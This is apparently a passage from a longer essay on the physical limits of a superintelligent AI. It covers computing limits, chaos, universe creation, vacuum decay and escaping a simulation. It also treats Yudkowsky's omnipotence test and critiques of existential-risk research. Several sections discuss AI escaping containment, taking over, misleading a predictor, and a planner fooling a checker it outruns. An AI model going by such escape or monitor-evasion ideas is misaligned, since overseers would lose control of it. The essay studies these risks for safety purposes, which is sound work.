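In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd derived a limit on computing speed that applies even if a computer erases nothing. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is a constant from quantum mechanics. The limit for one kilogram of matter, counting all the energy in its mass, is about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. A computer at that limit would be a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees, so nobody expects to build one. The limit for all the matter and energy in the reachable universe, which Ord estimates at about 10^53 kilograms, is roughly 5 × 10^103 operations a second.

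Whether computing could go on forever is a separate question. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that eternal life made of matter is implausible in any universe. Ord is slightly more open to the possibility. If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, a scheme that the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 might just allow endless computation on a finite supply of energy.

### Limits on prediction

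More computing power doesn't always bring better forecasts, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system such as the weather. Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that weather simulations become useless after about ten days. If errors double every day, measuring the atmosphere a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days, because a million is about 2^20. Quantum mechanics also limits how precise a measurement can be, so at some point the forecast can't be extended any further.

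Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may prevent even a superintelligence from predicting some human behaviour, which would make people harder to manipulate over long periods. One reader replied that people already manipulate one another very well without such predictions.

Another reply is that an agent can often steer what it can't predict. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it where the flippers can control it. People can't forecast next month's weather, but they can build roofs to keep the rain out. Chaos can even help, because an agent that measures a chaotic system precisely enough can get large effects from tiny pushes.

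But steering requires the agent to keep watching and correcting. Other readers of Heninger and Johnson noted that a chaotic system stops doing what an agent wants soon after the agent loses contact with it, and that other agents who react faster can cancel out a small push. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that depends on one message having an exact effect ten years later, but a much smaller one to a system that is connected to the internet and can adjust its plan every second.

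The advantage of constant correction disappears over cosmic distances. A system on Earth correcting a copy of itself in a galaxy a billion light years away would have to act on information at least a billion years old, and its instructions would take at least another billion years to arrive.

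## Other universes, simulations and assumed omnipotence

No probe, signal or instruction can travel faster than light. To threaten everything that exists, an AI on Earth would have to affect places that nothing sent from here can reach. Four ideas from physics and philosophy look at first as though they might allow this.

### Making a new universe

In *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling*, the cosmologist Guth describes how a universe could grow from only a speck of false vacuum, a state of space packed with energy that it can't quickly lose. Ordinary matter thins out as it expands, but a false vacuum keeps the same density. Its gravity also pushes outwards, so it doubles in size over and over. The negative energy of gravity balances the energy the false vacuum gains. At the energies Guth assumes, about 10 kilograms of false vacuum, in a space far smaller than a proton,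 could grow into everything astronomers can see.

The new universe would expand by creating its own space, so it wouldn't push ours aside. From outside it would look like a black hole. A wormhole would briefly join the two universes. *Primordial Black Holes and Wormholes from Domain Wall Networks* (2023), which studies how this might happen in nature, finds that the wormhole closes in about the time light takes to cross it. According to *Black holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains* (2021), nothing connects the new region to the old one once the black hole evaporates.

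An AI could hardly send anything into the new universe in time. Distances inside would have to grow at least 10^25-fold, which takes about 10^-32 seconds in Guth's example. The volume would grow 10^75-fold, scattering the particles of any machine or message too thinly to matter. The physicist Andrei Linde once suggested that a creator might instead leave a message in the new universe's physical constants, but this would not let the creator control what happened there.

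It is much less certain that anyone could make a universe at all. The false vacuum would have to be more than 10^58 times as dense as an atomic nucleus, and Guth calls it whimsical to assume that a future civilisation could handle such densities. A small bubble of false vacuum would normally collapse. Under the classical laws of gravity, a bubble that grows forever has to start from a singularity, a point where those laws break down, and nobody has one available.

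Farhi, Guth and Guven (1990), in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory*, asked whether a small bubble could become a large one by quantum tunnelling, in which a system gets past a barrier that it lacks the energy to cross. Their calculation produced a mathematical object that isn't an ordinary spacetime, so they could only conjecture that the process is possible. Another team got the same answer with a different method. At the energies in Guth's example, the chance of success is so small that he considers it "equivalent to zero" for a laboratory. The chance might be higher near the Planck scale, the enormous energy at which the quantum effects of gravity become strong. *Cosmological Consequences of Domain Walls Biased by Quantum Gravity* (2025) still describes much the same choice between a classical route that begins with a singularity and tunnelling, which would avoid one.

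An AI that managed this would add a universe without affecting any that already existed, but doing so could still be terrible. Reducing Suffering's *Lab universes creating infinite suffering* treats it as a moral danger. If the new universe contained creatures that suffered, nobody here could ever help them.

### Destroying the vacuum

Empty space in our own universe may also be a false vacuum, though a far less energetic one. If so, a small region could drop to a lower energy, and the change would spread outwards as a bubble, soon at almost the speed of light. Inside the bubble, the particles that make up atoms would behave differently. The bubble would arrive just behind its own light, so there would be almost no warning.

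The threat of vacuum decay rests on two premises: that our vacuum is unstable, and that somebody could set off its decay. The first is a serious possibility. If the standard theory of particles holds at very high energies, the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that a lower-energy state exists. The same calculations give our vacuum an expected lifetime enormously longer than the universe's present age. There is no evidence for the second premise. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays have long been colliding at higher energies than any particle accelerator could reach, without triggering vacuum decay. A superintelligence might create conditions that cosmic rays don't, but nobody knows what those conditions would be.

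Vacuum decay would be the most complete destruction that known physics might permit, and it would need no probes, fuel or factories. But it couldn't spread faster than light, so a bubble that started on Earth today would stay within the reachable universe and never reach most of the galaxies people can observe. It would also destroy the AI and anything the AI had built, so a system that wanted paperclips would have a strong reason to prevent it.

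### Leaving a simulation

If our world is a computer simulation, the speed of light is a rule of the program and may not apply outside it. Yampolskiy (2022), in *Hacking the Simulation*, asks whether someone inside a simulation could get out. He doesn't argue that we are in one, and the opinions he collects on how likely it is vary widely. Bostrom has put the chance at 20 to 50 per cent, the astronomer David Kipping at less than 50 per cent, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk at more than 99.9999999 per cent.

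Yampolskiy argues that if our world is a simulation, it is a larger box around any box we put an AI in. A superintelligence that can escape any box could therefore escape the simulation, and perhaps take people with it. If it can't escape the simulation, then at least one box works, and containment is possible in principle.

That second result may be less useful to engineers than it sounds because, as Yampolskiy points out, whoever built the simulation may be far more intelligent than anything inside it. Their box might hold our superintelligence even if our own box couldn't, and we would learn how to build a better one only if we could work out how theirs was made. Similarly, an AI that escaped from a human laboratory would have shown only that it could beat human engineers.

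He also lists things that have had no noticeable effect on any simulators, including praying aloud, running the Large Hadron Collider, and announcing that one no longer consents to being simulated. A commenter on *How to Escape From the Simulation*, a discussion of the same paper, objects that our world seems to receive nothing from outside. An AI in a sealed simulation would have nobody to study, unlike an AI in a laboratory, which can study the people who type questions to it. Information might still get out, since by Lampson's reasoning any running program affects the machine it runs on, but the AI wouldn't know whether anyone was looking or how they would interpret it.

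An AI that escaped a simulation would be only one level up, in the world running it. Its abilities there would depend on that world's physics, and that world might itself be a simulation. Yampolskiy also warns that even preparing to escape could lead the simulators to shut everything down, which would end our whole universe at once, including the parts no spacecraft could reach. This could happen only if we are simulated, somebody is watching, and they would respond this way, and there is no good evidence for any of the three.

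### Agents who reason alike

In a large enough universe, some distant agent may reason almost exactly as an agent here does. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory, argued that such agents could have reason to cooperate without communicating.

Suppose two agents are in regions that can never exchange a signal. Each can either work only for its own goal, which gives it 10 points and the other nothing, or compromise, which gives it 8 points and the other 6. The table shows the points for the agent in our region.

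| The agent here | The distant agent compromises | The distant agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Compromises | 14 | 8 |
| Doesn't | 16 | 10 |

The agent here gets 2 more points by refusing to compromise, whatever the distant agent does. But if the two are certain to choose alike, the only possible results are 14 points if both compromise and 10 if both refuse, so compromise looks better. If they are only likely to choose alike, the agent here can compare the probability that the distant agent compromises given that it does so itself with the probability given that it refuses. On this reasoning, compromise is better when the difference is more than one third, because the agent here gives up 2 points by compromising and gains 6 if the distant agent compromises.

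Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects matter, so the agent should refuse. Compromise can be the right choice under evidential decision theory, which also takes into account what the action is evidence of. Neither theory implies that the agent here changes anything in the distant region; the other agent would have made the same choice if the Earth had never formed.

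Oesterheld's argument therefore depends on a universe with enough similar agents in it, an AI that accepts something like evidential reasoning, and some idea of what the distant agents want. The first condition is plausible, the second is an open question, and the third looks very hard to meet. If all three held, the AI might treat the Earth differently. It could become more considerate, or it could help the distant agents by giving up things that people here need.

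In 2016, Paul Christiano described a stranger case involving the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction. The method considers every program that could have produced the data seen so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^-n. One such program might simulate an entire universe whose inhabitants have guessed that somebody is predicting in this way. They could produce data that matched the predictor's observations for a long time and then changed to mislead it. If their program were 10 bits shorter than the shortest program that kept predicting correctly, it would get about a thousand times the weight.

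An AI here could try to mislead a predictor in another universe by the same method. Its behaviour would matter there because the predictor would be calculating what happens here, but nothing would leave our universe. Like Lampson's leaky tax program, the AI would need a receiver, in this case a predictor that simulates our universe and relies on the result. The predictor could protect itself by using a different method of prediction. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so the threat is to approximations of it that somebody would first have to build.

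### Older superintelligences

A superintelligence built on Earth might be outclassed by beings beyond it. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale. He thinks such a host probably exists, since there are several ways it could arise. Our world may be a simulation run by other beings. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, other universes might contain more, and there may be gods. A superintelligence built here would then be a newcomer, with practical reasons to respect whatever rules the others had settled on.

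An escaped AI could threaten more than our own world only if other worlds exist. But if there are a vast number of them, some probably contain systems that started billions of years earlier, which complicates the view that an escaped AI would threaten everything.

Those systems might be no help to us. Bostrom accepts that there may be regions the host can't physically reach, and ours could be one. The host might still have some influence by predicting how a newcomer would behave and then rewarding or disappointing it in places the host does control. For this to work, the newcomer would have to care about those places and work out the terms for itself, as in Oesterheld's argument. The host's wishes might also not suit people. Bostrom suggests that if AIs whose makers failed to give them the intended goals mostly end up with the same goal, and such AIs make up most of the host, the host might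 want our attempt to fail in the same way.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that all this rests on assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens expand, and whether very different minds come to think alike. It argues that these assumptions need better support and asks whether the idea can be tested. I can't think of an observation that would count against the idea, so it is a poor basis for either fear or comfort.

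### Omnipotence as a design test

Engineers can still use the idea of unlimited power even if no AI could have it. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks them to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it. If the AI would then do harm, he says they should treat that as a bug and change the design.

His reason is that a design that fails the test is safe only as long as someone's guess about the AI's limits is right, and people are unlikely to guess well when they can't survey the system's options. He compares such a design to a rocket whose software would crash and blow up the engines if four planets ever lined up. NASA would fix the fault even if no such alignment was due for a century. The comparison is imperfect because the planets will eventually line up, whereas no machine will become all-powerful. But a fault that appears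 in an extreme case may also appear in a milder one that nobody thought to check.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a pause button. Programmers who plan to press it when they see an unexpected gain in ability are assuming that they can react in time. He would have the AI itself detect the gain and stop until somebody approved it. An AI passes the test if it notices that something very odd has happened and suspends itself, even if it couldn't use unlimited power wisely. He also prefers a list of permitted kinds of plan to a list of forbidden ones, because new options then stay off limits until people have considered them.

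The test rules out some designs that look safe under ordinary conditions. The agent that wants a million paperclips stops checking them only because each round uses resources. An all-powerful agent could check without using any, so it would never stop. The cautious agent with a secure supply of computing power holds back from a takeover only because the attempt might fail, and with unlimited power it would be certain to succeed. Every enclosure also fails the test, since an all-powerful AI could leave it.

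Yudkowsky still wants engineers to use enclosures. They would first design an AI that doesn't try to open unapproved channels, then put its computer in a metal cage that blocks radio signals in case the design has failed. They can rely on the laws of physics as they understand them when building the cage. He objects to building an AI that searches for a way out and trusting the cage to hold it, even if everyone expects the search to find nothing.

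This seems like good advice to me, but engineers can follow it only when they know their system's goal. They can work out how the paperclip agent would behave because somebody has written down its goal. Nobody can yet read the goals of a large neural network, so we can't tell whether one would pass.

Christiano raised a different difficulty in the comments on Arbital. An AI may consist of many parts, and the world may contain many AIs. He asked whether a design also has to be safe if one part becomes all-knowing and the rest don't. Suppose one part proposes plans and another checks them for danger. If only the planner improves, it may find plans that the checker can't recognise as harmful. He thought safety in this case would be nice to have but ambitious to demand. He didn't expect such large gaps to open unnoticed in normal operation, and he thought people could say fairly precisely how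 small a gap had to be.

Yudkowsky replied that the demand does apply. He said the designers should have the AI detect when the planner gets too far ahead, and then restrain it or shut down. He asked what would keep the system safe otherwise. Another commenter answered that Christiano had called the situation unlikely, not safe.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Yudkowsky's detector needs a threshold, so it can work only if people can say how large a gap is too large, and Christiano said they could. They differ over whether anyone should rely on the gap staying small without a detector. A detector seems worth having even if Christiano is right that it would rarely go off, but the harder problem is building one that the planner can't fool.

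### What attention to the worst case costs

Some critics think this habit of imagining the worst is itself harmful. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially when researchers are short of resources.

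Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the most detailed case in their review, *AI going rogue?* They searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024 and read 81 papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none discussed the chips, money, institutions or politics that a dangerous AI would depend on. Many gave probabilities and dates, which the reviewers think make guesses look more precise than they are. They want researchers to spend less effort on the largest possible harm and more on who owns AI, what it runs on and how people use it. They argue that public attention is limited, so attention to one imagined future leaves less for other things.

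Their complaint about missing conditions is a good one, because many of the best reasons to doubt that an escaped AI would quickly become unstoppable come from studying chips, factories and power supplies. Researchers can study these physical requirements and still take an extreme outcome seriously. However, the review covers only indexed journals and, by its own account, misses some of the field. Its search also predates Whitfill and Wu's work on chip shortages, Vermeer's on emergency shutdowns and Binder's on automated industry, all of which examine these conditions.

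The claim about attention is partly testable. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in which 10,800 people in total saw headlines about AI as a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't settle the effect on funding and regulation, where Bareis and colleagues see much of the damage.

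*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds little evidence that concern about existential risk displaces regulation of present harms. In 2024, for instance, California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes and other current problems. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but anyone can check the examples. The paper also concedes that the two concerns sometimes conflict. Removing bias from training data might be a priority for someone worried about today's systems but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

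Experts don't seem fixated on a single disaster either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts, who each chose the three risk areas that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power with 23.5 per cent.

The criticism is strongest against arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Suppose one project would remove a 1 per cent chance of losing the Earth, and another would remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing a quadrillion inhabited planets. The first saves a hundredth of a planet on average and the second saves a thousand, so the second looks 100,000 times as good. But the one-in-a-trillion figure is made up, and anyone who reasons this way can justify neglecting almost any real problem by imagining a larger one.

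A defender of the omnipotence test doesn't need that arithmetic, because the test doesn't involve estimating how likely unlimited power is. The test also leads to changes that are useful now. An AI that stops and asks when it finds it has access nobody approved is safer in a hospital or a bank, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.
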